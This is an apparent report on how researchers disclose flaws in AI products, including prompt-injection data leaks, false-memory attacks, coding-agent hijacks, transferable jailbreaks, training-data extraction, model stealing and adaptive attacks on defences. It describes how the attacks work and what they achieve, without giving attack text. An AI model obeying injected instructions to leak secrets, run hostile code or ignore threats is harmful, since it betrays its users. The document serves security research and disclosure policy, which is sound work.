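| Image leak in ChatGPT | Early April 2023 | Discussion, no repair | By 14 April 2023 | Partial fix on the web, December 2023 |
| Image leak in Claude | 12 July 2023 | Confirmed 18 July | After the fix | 26 July 2023 |
| False memories in ChatGPT | May 2024 | Closed as a safety issue | Before September 2024 | Still possible in September 2024 |
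| Theft of chats through planted memories | June 2024 | None listed | 20 September 2024 | Mac app repaired in September, before the talk |

The ChatGPT data leak had been public for eight months before OpenAI acted in December 2023, so publication alone was evidently not enough to prompt a fix. Roman Samoilenko, another researcher, had found the leak independently of Rehberger, and Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, linked to his account on 14 April. Rehberger published on 12 December, and the mitigation was in place at most nine days later. TechRadar reported that OpenAI released its safety checks "following the disclosure", and the short gap could suggest that Rehberger's publication prompted them.

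The December publication may still have mattered. It showed the leak in a product that strangers could build and share, and it included a working demonstration of password theft. OpenAI may have rushed out a check it was already preparing, or it may have planned to release the check that week anyway. Designing and building the check probably took more than nine days, so the publication is more likely to have affected the timing than to have prompted the work.

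Anthropic's fix shows that a vendor may act on a private report before the researcher has published anything about its product. But the private report may not have been the only reason for the fix, because the technique had already been public for three months and Anthropic could expect others to try it on Claude. The same doubt applies to Microsoft's fix in May.

The memory case is the strongest evidence against publication as the main cause of fixes. Rehberger published the false-memory attack, and OpenAI did not stop it. He reported the theft of conversations privately in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app before his talk. The date of the talk could have worked as a deadline, but Rehberger's timeline doesn't show whether OpenAI knew of it. A simpler explanation is that the June report showed an obvious harm and used a way of sending data out that OpenAI had already begun to block on the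 web. OpenAI could act on that report without solving prompt injection, unlike the report it had closed in May.

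## Papers and conference talks that set the publication date, 2005 to 2026

Researchers often publish a flaw in a conference talk or academic paper, and the publication date then works as a disclosure deadline. Conference organisers announce their dates long in advance. USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, announced 13 months ahead that its security symposium would open on 11 August 2027 (*Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers*, 2026).

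A vendor can ask the researcher for more time, but neither of them can change the conference date. The researcher could withdraw and lose the publication or speaking slot, but it may be too late to do so. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another large academic conference, does not let authors withdraw a paper once reviewers have sent their comments.

Conference organisers also schedule talks without regard to when a flaw will be repaired. Project Zero gives every vendor the same 90 days, but a conference date is fixed, so the vendor's time depends on how early the researcher reports the flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw in January and reports it in late July gives the vendor private notice before an August talk but almost no time for a repair.

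### Michael Lynn and Cisco, 2005

In July 2005 Cisco tried to stop a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems, planned to show how an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Cisco had already patched the flaw he described, according to TechSpot's *Security researcher quits job to defy Cisco*, but Lynn argued that customers with older software were still at risk.

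Cisco and ISS decided in early July that Lynn should not give the talk. The week before the conference, they learned that an early draft was in the printed proceedings. eWeek reported in *Cisco Tries to Quash Vulnerability Talk at Black Hat* that by the morning of the talk, 20 pages were missing from the conference book and nobody was handing out the CDs. Lynn resigned from ISS that morning, 27 July, and gave the talk anyway. Schneier quotes him in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (2005) as telling the audience that he expected both companies to sue him.

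Lynn and Black Hat agreed to a permanent injunction against further discussing his presentation on a flaw in Cisco's IOS software. Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) called the disclosure irresponsible. The company said it objected to how Lynn and Black Hat had handled the flaw, not to Lynn's finding it. Lynn obeyed the order but did not regret the talk, according to eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw* (2005).

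Less than a day after the injunction, Lynn's slides were on several busy websites and mailing lists, Tech Monitor (2005) reported, and the leaked file included technical details he had left out of the live talk. Cisco and ISS dropped their suit against Black Hat more than three months later, after wiping Lynn's material from the conference's records.

Cisco had very little control over publication by the time it went to court, because the organisers had already printed the proceedings and other people had copies of the slides. The case doesn't show whether a conference date makes vendors repair flaws sooner, since Cisco had a patch before Lynn spoke.

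### Three papers on AI models, 2023 and 2024

AI researchers often post a preprint before any conference, so they choose the publication date themselves. The following three papers all appeared first as preprints.

**Jailbreaks that transfer between models.** *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023) described a program that automatically finds universal jailbreaks. Zou, Wang and colleagues developed the jailbreaks on models that anyone could download, then found that many also worked on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

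Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but did not say when. They left the full jailbreaks out of the paper and expected its examples to stop working. But they released their code, so a vendor that blocked every example would still have been exposed to new jailbreaks generated with it.

More notice would probably not have helped, because Zou and colleagues doubted that vendors could adequately address the underlying problem at all. They argued that publication added little harm because the method was simple, similar ones were already in the literature, and people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks. They expected the risk to grow as companies let models act on their own, so this argument is weaker for a similar paper today.

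**Training data from ChatGPT.** In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that an unusual request could make ChatGPT print passages from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200 in fees. Some of the output contained real people's contact details.

The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* gives a detailed timeline. One of the researchers noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, while working on something else. The team understood what it was on 31 July, when they matched the output to a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

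The post distinguishes blocking an exploit from fixing the vulnerability behind it. OpenAI could easily have filtered out that particular request, but ChatGPT would still have memorized the data, and a different request might have extracted it. Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data* reported that OpenAI had blocked the exploit. But the article's description of the block closely matches two options that Nasr and colleagues had only suggested, so it is weak evidence of what the company changed.

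Nasr and colleagues thought the attack worked on only one commercial model. Two years later, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reported the same kind of breakdown in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not in OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The experimenters did not try to extract training data. In earlier tests that they cite on another Gemini model, only 0.35% of the text produced after a breakdown was a verbatim copy, so the attack may no longer have been an efficient way to get data.

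*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could copy the final layer of some OpenAI and Google models through the API, the interface that developers' programs use to query a model. Copying that layer from two older OpenAI models cost under $20. One layer is not enough to run a model, but it reveals the model's width, a clue to its overall size that vendors often keep secret.

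Carlini and colleagues had known of the method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) since 2020, but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They built a demonstration in November and notified vendors in December, according to their blog post of the same name. Google changed its API after the 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out later that month.

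Both companies restricted the use of two API settings together, which made the attack much more expensive without ruling it out. Anthropic had never offered one of those settings, so the attack did not work on its models. OpenAI had approved the tests on its models, and it confirmed the results. It also asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they agreed.

| Flaw | Discovery | Notice | Publication | Vendors' changes |
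|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable jailbreaks | Not stated | Before publication, no date given | July 2023 | Researchers expected vendors to block the examples |
| Training data in ChatGPT | 11 July 2023, understood on 31 July | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | OpenAI reportedly blocked the exploit |
| Copying a model's final layer | 2020, practical from October 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 | Google and OpenAI restricted their APIs before publication |

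The 90-day deadline worked best for the API flaw, which was the most like an ordinary bug. Google and OpenAI could change which settings they offered, and outsiders could check whether they had. For the other two flaws, a vendor could block the known examples in 90 days, but removing the cause would have taken much more than a filter.

It is harder to tell whether the deadline produced the API changes. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they worked with the affected companies to have mitigations in place before publishing, so they may have held the paper until OpenAI was ready. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, which probably helped get their report taken seriously. An independent researcher who reported the same flaw with the same 90-day deadline might have waited longer for a response.

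In two of the three cases, other people found the same thing independently. Several researchers noticed the odd ChatGPT behaviour in early August 2023, before OpenAI received a report, though they did not realise that the output was training data. Another team discovered the API flaw at about the same time as Carlini and colleagues. Both cases are a reason to report flaws early, even when publication is months away.

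### What two academic conferences require

USENIX told authors submitting to its 2026 symposium to notify vendors as soon as they discovered a flaw, unless they had strong reasons to wait. Reviewers could reject a paper if its authors had not notified the vendor before submitting it and gave no convincing argument for the delay. For flaws that affect many organisations, USENIX suggested going through a coordinator. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, and it refers authors to the 2026 guidelines. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

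For its 2027 meeting, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy strongly recommends that authors notify vendors by the time they submit a paper, but doesn't require it until the rebuttal deadline, when answers to reviewers' questions are due. The chairs will consider a longer delay only in exceptional cases.

Neither conference sets a minimum number of days between notice and publication. This matters most at the IEEE symposium, where authors must send in the final paper within a month of acceptance and the organisers publish it immediately, before the talks in May. On USENIX's calendar, acceptance comes three weeks after the rebuttal period. If the gap at the IEEE symposium is similar, a vendor notified on the last permitted day could have about seven weeks before publication.

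Both conferences also let authors post a preprint during review, so each conference sets only the latest date on which an accepted paper becomes public.

These rules also cover AI flaws. USENIX lists prompt injection, jailbreaks and model stealing among the attacks it accepts papers about. Researchers can meet a duty to notify even when a flaw has no complete fix, but deciding when to release the attack code is harder. For 2026, USENIX normally expected authors to share their code, but accepted that they might withhold it to prevent misuse before defences were in place. Researchers publishing a jailbreak would have to decide whether a partial defence was enough to release the code.

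USENIX's reviewers can reject a paper because the vendor hasn't heard about the flaw. Black Hat's organisers saw their role differently in 2005. In an account written after the lawsuit, they defended the speaker's freedom to publish and asked how people could make informed decisions about risks if someone had "neutered" the content.

### Counting back from a conference date

A researcher who wants to present a flaw at USENIX Security on 11 August 2027 and give the vendor at least 90 days' notice must report it by 13 May. If customers have to install the patch themselves, adding Project Zero's extra 30 days moves that deadline up to 13 April. The dates below are for USENIX's second submission round, whose papers all come out on the conference's opening day.

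| Vendor receives the report | Why that day | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2027 | Deadline for submitting the paper | 197 |
| 13 April | Last day for 90 days plus 30 to install a patch | 120 |
| 6 May | USENIX tells authors whether it has accepted the paper | 97 |
| 13 May | Last day for 90 days | 90 |

A researcher who waits until a paper is accepted can still give 90 days' notice, with a week to spare, but not 120. Waiting would also go against USENIX's guidelines, under which researchers are expected to give notice before submission.

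The first round leaves vendors less time. USENIX notifies authors of acceptance on 3 December 2026, final papers are due on 14 January 2027, and USENIX publishes them after that. A researcher who reports the flaw on acceptance could leave the vendor as little as 42 days. To give the vendor 90 days before 14 January, the researcher would have to report it by 16 October. Authors can instead ask USENIX to hold the paper until August, which would give a vendor notified on 3 December 251 days.

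The last fair day also depends on the flaw. For a hosted service, 13 May would be late enough because users have nothing to install. If several vendors have the same flaw, the researcher should count from the day the last vendor receives the report. For prompt injection, deployers could use the 90 days to restrict what their AI systems can do, if somebody includes them in the embargo.

### Many disclosures in August

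Conference dates can make many flaws public at once. USENIX scheduled WOOT, its conference on attack techniques, for 10 and 11 August 2026 (*WOOT '26 Call for Papers*). The USENIX security symposium was due to begin the next day, when all second-round papers and all embargoed first-round papers would be released. In the same week, Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, linked to a paper on recovering the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

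This burdens deployers, who may need to check several products in the same few days. Vendors have less reason to object if researchers reported the flaws when they found them. A vendor that learns of a flaw in January can repair it in March, even if the paper comes out in August. But holding the paper until August keeps users uninformed for almost seven months, including the months after the repair.

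The main argument for a fixed date is that vendors act when they know one is coming, but the evidence for this is thin. Google and OpenAI changed their APIs around the end of a 90-day notice period, and OpenAI repaired its Mac app before Rehberger's talk in 2024, but either company might have done the same without a date. An ordinary 90-day deadline can also put pressure on vendors without the crowding. Nasr and colleagues showed this by publishing in November, as did Carlini and colleagues by publishing in March.

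A conference date may be more useful to researchers without Project Zero's reputation. A vendor may doubt that an individual will publish on day 90, but it can see the talk listed in the conference programme.

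## Publication after silence or refusal, 2024 to 2026

A publication date puts pressure on a vendor only if somebody there reads the report. Some vendors never reply, and others reply that the behaviour falls outside their rules. The researcher then has to decide whether there is still a reason to wait before publishing.

### What vendors' policies cover

Piao and colleagues took their 264 companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research company, keeps for nine AI categories. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found a policy or a contact address for 168 companies, but only 48, or 18% of the full sample, mentioned AI flaws. The findings about which flaws vendors accept come from those 48.

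Vendors were most likely to accept reports of flaws that they defined by what an attacker gains. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine of the ten that mentioned copying a model accepted reports of that. Only 10 of 22 accepted reports of harmful output, and one of seven accepted reports of hallucination, where a model states something false. Vendors may therefore accept or reject the same prompt injection depending on how the researcher describes it. In 2024 OpenAI closed Rehberger's report about false memories, but repaired the app after he showed that an attacker could use them to steal conversations.

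Vendors gave several reasons for exclusions besides expected behaviour:

- **No demonstrated impact.** Eight vendors gave this reason. Asana, for example, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- **Not reproducible.** Five vendors excluded results that they could not obtain consistently.
- **Low risk.** Four vendors accepted the risk, which GitHub described as a trade-off between security and usability.
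- **No possible patch.** Two vendors gave this reason. One was OpenAI, which wrote that such issues "cannot be fixed directly".

Most of these reasons concern whether the behaviour matters, and few vendors said outright that they couldn't fix it. A vendor's reason for turning down a report affects whether it can reasonably ask for secrecy afterwards.

A written policy is only a rough guide to what a vendor will do. Piao and colleagues classed 115 companies as silent on AI flaws. One was Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, yet it had already patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Ten vendors ran private bounty programmes whose rules outsiders could not read. Gartner's lists may leave out smaller companies, and the study did not track whether anyone answered individual reports.

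### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger published 29 posts in August 2025, mostly about coding agents, which are AI systems that read and write code and can run commands on a computer. He wrote in Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) that he had privately told every coding agent vendor about the flaws before publishing. Many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days, but others ignored him for months.

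The campaign's website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), said it would publicise unresponsive vendors to encourage "accountability and timely action". Rehberger did not publish a tally of the results. Two of the post titles listed in Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* describe flaws in the coding agent Amp as fixed. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) lists a third Amp flaw as fixed.

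At least 12 of the 29 posts came out without word of a complete fix. They concern six products:

| Product | What an attacker could do | Private report | Vendor's response | Published in 2025 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Read a user's past chats | October 2024 | No update on a fix | 1 August | 274 to 304 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Take over the machine it worked on | 10 June 2025 | Closed the same day | 2 August | 53 |
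| Devin, from Cognition | Steal keys and take over its machine | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then silence | 6 to 8 August | 122 to 124 |
| OpenHands, from All-Hands AI | Steal an access key and take over its machine | 13 March 2025 | Agreed to look, then silence | 9 and 10 August | 149 and 150 |
| Jules, from Google | Steal files and give the agent hidden instructions | 21 and 26 May 2025 | Asked to see drafts, gave no status | 13 and 15 August | 84 and 81 |
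| Windsurf | Steal a developer's secrets and plant false memories | 30 May 2025 | Acknowledged, then silence until the posts began | August | About 90 |

Only the Codex report was refused outright. In the other cases, Rehberger had no decision to challenge and no date to wait for. All five vendors had received his reports, so the lack of a reporting channel at 36% of companies is only part of the problem.

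The waiting times varied so much because Rehberger published everything in the same month. For the Jules reports, Google got less than the 90 days that its own Project Zero allows other companies. But Google had known about one of the flaws for much longer. Rehberger had told the company on 22 February 2024 that its Gemini models obeyed instructions written in invisible characters. According to Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Google accepted this as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. The invisible instructions still worked in Jules 540 days after that first report, so Google's acceptance of the bug had not helped users by then.

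### OpenHands, from report to reply

Embrace the Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* gives the most complete timeline in the series. The flaw it describes let a malicious web page make the OpenHands agent leak the key to a user's GitHub account.

- **13 March 2025:** Rehberger reports the flaw through the project's private security page.
- **30 March:** After an unanswered reminder, he opens a public ticket saying that nobody is reviewing security reports. Someone confirms there that the team will look at his.
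- **31 March:** He drops the flaw from a conference keynote because there is no fix.
- **18 June:** On day 97 he asks for news and gets no reply.
- **10 July:** He tells the company that he will publish in August.
- **9 August:** He publishes. A reply arrives the same day.

The public ticket got an answer without revealing anything about the flaw, but it didn't get the flaw fixed. A researcher can post a complaint like this before resorting to publication, at least when the vendor has a public place for it.

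The August reply may have had nothing to do with the post, because Rehberger had also sent a separate e-mail the day before. Windsurf's reply is easier to connect with publication. Embrace the Red's *Windsurf* reports that the company got in touch after the first Windsurf post came out and said it would work on fixes, but gave no date. By then Rehberger had waited about three months, during which Windsurf's chief executive and other core staff had left.

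A vendor that doesn't reply may still be working on a fix. Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how Rehberger noticed that OpenAI had changed part of its check on image addresses, then asked several times for an update before publishing. OpenAI strengthened that check at about the same time. If it was already working on the repair, a short reply could have given him a reason to wait a little longer.

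### Why some flaws stayed open

Willison found that an "alarming number" of the vendors had not fixed a reported problem within 90 or 120 days. He thought most of the flaws remained unfixed because fixing them would make the product much less useful. Devin fits this explanation. Rehberger found that a web page could get it to download and run a hostile program. In Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, he advised Cognition to block outgoing connections by default and require a user's approval for sensitive actions. Both changes would limit an agent that people buy to work unsupervised.

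But some of the unfixed flaws had simple repairs. OpenHands, Devin, Jules and Windsurf all leaked data through images, a route that other vendors had closed in their chatbots in 2023. Embrace the Red's *Google Jules* says this "can be fixed quite easily". Google still moved Jules from testing to general release, although as far as Rehberger could tell, the weaknesses were not fully repaired. These companies probably left the image leaks open because nobody had made fixing them a priority, rather than because a fix would have made the products less useful.

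Instructions hidden in invisible characters also had a workable remedy. Embrace the Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* notes that many applications strip out these characters before they reach the model, and that OpenAI generally deals with them in its models or API. This doesn't stop prompt injection through ordinary text, but a developer can at least see those instructions. A disclosure deadline would have been reasonable for this fix.

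### More reports about Windsurf and Cursor

Other researchers were reporting similar problems to Windsurf. HiddenLayer (2025), a security company, found that a file in a coding project could make Windsurf send a secret key to an outside server, even when the user had turned off automatic execution. It reported this on 1 August, followed up on 14 August, and had received no response by 18 September. It published on 17 October, 77 days after its first report.

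On 5 September, Tenable (2025) suggested that Windsurf address a flaw in its tool for reading web pages by requiring the user's approval before the tool runs. Embrace the Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* explains that Rehberger had reported a problem with the same tool in May and recommended a similar change. Tenable told Windsurf that it planned to publish on 13 October, and sent reminders on 2 and 9 October asking for an update. OX Security wrote to Windsurf on 12 October about outdated browser components in its editor, and had received no reply when it published.

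These reports weaken the case for keeping the web-reading flaw secret, because Tenable had reached the same tool as Rehberger and an attacker could have done so too. The reports also make it less likely that Windsurf ignored Rehberger because of something particular to him or his report.

In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a code editor that Rehberger describes as based on Windsurf's code, which Google had licensed for about $2.4 billion. He found that it still had flaws he had reported to Windsurf in May. About a week after the launch he published five of them in Embrace the Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, leaving out the attack text. By then Google had begun listing known issues on a public page and said it was working on fixes.

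Willison also linked to a demonstration by PromptArmor, another security company, in which a malicious online guide made Antigravity collect a user's credentials and send them out. Once Google had listed the issues publicly, little was left to keep secret except the attack text. Rehberger held back other Antigravity flaws and said he would describe each one after Google fixed it, declined to fix it or let a deadline pass.

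Vendors can leave ordinary software bugs open too. Mindgard, a security company, reported on 15 December 2025 that just opening a malicious project in Cursor could run an attacker's program on a developer's computer. By Mindgard's account, the flaw was still there more than six months and 197 versions later, although it had reported it several times. The attack did not involve prompt injection or any other manipulation of a model, and Cursor could evidently ship updates quickly, so the difficulty of repairing AI models does not explain the delay.

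### A jailbreak report to xAI

Publishing a flaw in a coding agent can help its users, who can switch off a feature or move to another product. Publishing a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions helps much less, because the people at risk may not use the product.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety research programme MATS, found a universal jailbreak in October 2025 in a model from xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The company's bounty programme excluded problems with models and told researchers to send them to a safety e-mail address. He sent screenshots of several harmful answers there, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but got only an automated reply.

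The article made xAI's silence public in August 2026, about ten months later, without describing the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to publish because attackers could use it to collect dangerous information before the vendor blocks it. Publishing the jailbreak's text would have put more pressure on xAI, but third parties could have done almost nothing to protect themselves.

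Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some vendors may stay silent because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help someone sue for negligence. They do not show that this was xAI's reason. A neglected inbox could also explain the silence, and the person who sent the report would not be able to tell which it was.

They also tried Google's reporting tools. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they cannot explain the method that produced it and receive no acknowledgement. A separate legal form carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. OpenAI and Anthropic accept some jailbreaks through bounty programmes, but participants generally have to agree to confidentiality terms first.

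### Whether a refusal ends the duty to wait

The main argument for publishing after a vendor refuses to fix a flaw is that a longer embargo will not help, while users remain exposed without knowing it. Project Zero follows this reasoning, and Rehberger applies the same rule in a statement about Antigravity.

The Codex case supports this argument. OpenAI turned off the agent's internet access by default, but offered users a preset list of approved sites from which it could download software. Rehberger found that an attacker could rent a server under one of the approved addresses and use it to take control of the agent's machine. OpenAI closed his report as "Not Applicable" on the day he sent it, according to Embrace the Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*. Users could protect themselves by writing their own list of sites, but only if someone told them that the preset was unsafe.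 OpenAI already warned customers about the general risk of internet access, which may be why it saw no separate flaw, but customers would not have known from that warning to avoid the preset.

A vendor's best answer is that something can harm people without being a security bug. A won't-fix ruling may decide only which team handles a report and whether the researcher gets paid. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, that excluded AI issues from their main programmes but offered another way to report them. Google has a separate programme for abuse because, it says, such risks are often part of how a product works. A company could consistently say that a jailbreak like the xAI one doesn't belong in its bug bounty and that posting it would be dangerous.

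This answer is convincing about harm, but it doesn't justify every request for secrecy. A vendor that rejects a report because it has no security impact can't easily argue that publishing the same report would endanger people. A vendor that believes the danger is real should be able to say who is reviewing the report and how it will reduce the harm, even if it can't fully fix the flaw, and a request for secrecy without these commitments mainly protects the vendor from embarrassment.

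A vendor has a stronger case for secrecy when it admits that a flaw is serious but says it can't repair it, because the request is at least consistent with that admission. But the embargo could last indefinitely, since a repair may never come, and customers would keep using the product without knowing about a risk they might have avoided. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work, since some methods can block a whole class of them from a few examples. A vendor that claims a repair is infeasible should therefore have to explain why partial measures would not help.

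A refusal can also be mistaken or temporary. OpenAI closed the Codex report within a day, which left little time to investigate it. Piao and colleagues found five vendors that made exceptions to their exclusions when a researcher could demonstrate harm, and the bank Nubank described its exclusion of AI reports as temporary. Before publishing, a researcher can reasonably ask the vendor to reconsider, with a clearer demonstration and a short deadline for the answer. Rehberger waited 53 days after the Codex refusal to publish, though his account does not mention a second request.

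A researcher who no longer owes the vendor any delay may still have good reason to withhold the attack text for the sake of other people. Rehberger did this with ChatGPT and Windsurf, describing what an attacker could steal but leaving out the text that made the attack work. Withholding is harder with Codex, because anyone who warns users which address on the preset list is unsafe also shows attackers where to rent a server. OpenAI could have removed that address from the list before anyone published it.

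## The argument over publishing attacks on flaws that cannot be closed, 2025 to 2026

When a vendor closes a route for stealing data, the prompt injection that used it usually still works. From 2025, security researchers argued about whether to publish these injections. Some wanted to publish working attacks immediately because no fix was coming, while others wanted to keep them private for the same reason.

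### How well prompt injection resists repair

In October 2025 *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, reported beating 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had claimed that almost no attacks got through, often after testing against a fixed list of old attacks. The researchers instead let the attacker adapt, using programs that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. More than 500 people also tried attacks by hand in an online competition.

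Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences relied on instructions, such as marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request. They let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of the adapted ones.
- For one model trained to resist injection, the figure rose from 2% to 96%.
- Three programs that screen text for attacks failed more than 90% of the time, and a fourth failed 71% of the time.
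- One defence ran each task twice and compared the model's actions. Attacks beat it 76% of the time, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

The attackers had ample computing power, and some could see how suspicious a detector rated each attempt. An outsider attacking a live product might have neither advantage. The rates therefore show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but they do not measure how often criminals do. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

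Two months later, David C of the NCSC called language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. He argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but not a language model. OpenAI reached a similar view of Atlas, its web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". At Google, Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also rejected the idea that a company could solve the problem and move on.

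Some later results are more encouraging. In July 2026, *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 contest, though those people had never seen GPT-5.6 and could not adapt to it. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested models against attackers that could adapt. Models may well have improved since 2025, but even the most robust one tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and only 66% at the largest budget.

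Defences outside the model have done better in at least one test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker tried to extract secrets from a model, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But checking answers for secrets is easier than judging whether an agent should send an e-mail. For defences that restrict an agent's actions, the result of a strong adaptive attack was still unknown, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

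### Bargury's case for sharing attacks at once

In April 2025 Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, published *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* on his blog, mbgsec. Vendors had begun asking researchers to report prompt injections privately, which implied that publishing them was irresponsible. Bargury objected to treating each successful injection as a secret. He argued that blocking one prompt does little for users, because another often appears the same day, and that calling the flaw "fixed" makes defenders less careful.

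Bargury sees prompt injection as the result of a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user, so a vendor that gives an agent more power also accepts more risk. Each injection shows customers what could go wrong because of that choice, which they need to see to make an informed decision. Bargury would therefore treat injections like malware, which security companies share as soon as possible without waiting for Microsoft or Apple to change their operating systems.

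He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, since a vendor may not realise it has made a risky choice. That distinction usually works. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, estimates that about 95% of the time the real bug is what the application lets the model do after an injection. For example, if an assistant can e-mail a stranger without asking, the developer can require the user's approval. Thacker, a professional bug hunter, complains that companies reject such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, although each needs a different repair.

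Thacker's remaining 5% are harder. Suppose an AI system reviews security logs, and an attacker hides text in a log that makes the system ignore a real threat. The harm is the system's wrong judgement, so there is no outgoing message to block. Having a human check every log would defeat the system's purpose. Thacker accepts that companies may have to live with this risk. Miessler, in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replies that people who accept a risk should still treat it as an active vulnerability and try to reduce it.

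Bargury's company, Zenity, has followed his distinction. It found that a calendar invitation could make the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser read files on a user's computer and send them to an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you*, Zenity reported this privately, and Perplexity fixed the part of the problem in the browser before publication. Bargury still called the weakness inherent in such systems. The agent remained open to manipulation, but Perplexity could use the private period to change what a manipulated agent was able to do.

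### Testing the malware comparison

Security companies share malware so that others can recognise it. Bargury notes that they often share a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, which helps defenders identify a program but cannot be run. A hash would be nearly useless for an injection, because changing one word produces a different hash and the attack may still work. Defenders would need the text itself, which anyone who has it could use to carry out the attack.

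Fewer people can use a shared injection for defence, too. A company can install antivirus software on its own computers without the operating system vendor's help, but with a hosted assistant, usually only the vendor can put a filter in front of the model. Deployers that build their own products might benefit from a shared collection of attacks because they can screen the documents they pass to a model, which someone who just uses the assistant can't do.

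In October 2025 OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, compared prompt injection to computer viruses and described a system for quickly blocking new attack campaigns. In mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Bargury dismissed such blocking as public relations and predicted that lists of bad prompts would fail as antivirus lists had. He wanted hard limits on what an agent may do without human involvement.

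This weakens his argument for sharing the text of each attack. Antivirus companies share samples largely so they can block them. If blocking injections is pointless, the remaining benefit of sharing the text is to persuade people, and a video or a description of the damage can do that without giving others text to copy.

Evidence from real attacks gives more support to blocking. In April 2026 Google searched an archive of public web pages for known prompt injection patterns. Google said most of the injection text it found was in educational or research material. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company as saying that the rest came mostly from individual site owners running experiments or pranks, who had not replicated more advanced attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that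 Forcepoint, a security company, caught real attacks by matching stock phrases. A simple filter could stop attackers like these. But a search for known phrases misses anyone who avoids them, and Google left out social media. SecurityWeek also reported that malicious attempts had increased in recent months.

More skilled attackers can work around a vendor's response. Researchers at SafeBreach used calendar invitations to hijack Google's Gemini, and Google then strengthened its defences. In The Hacker News' *WhatsApp, Slack Notifications Could Hijack Google Gemini on Android* (2026), SafeBreach's Or Yair describes getting past the new defences with a message notification.

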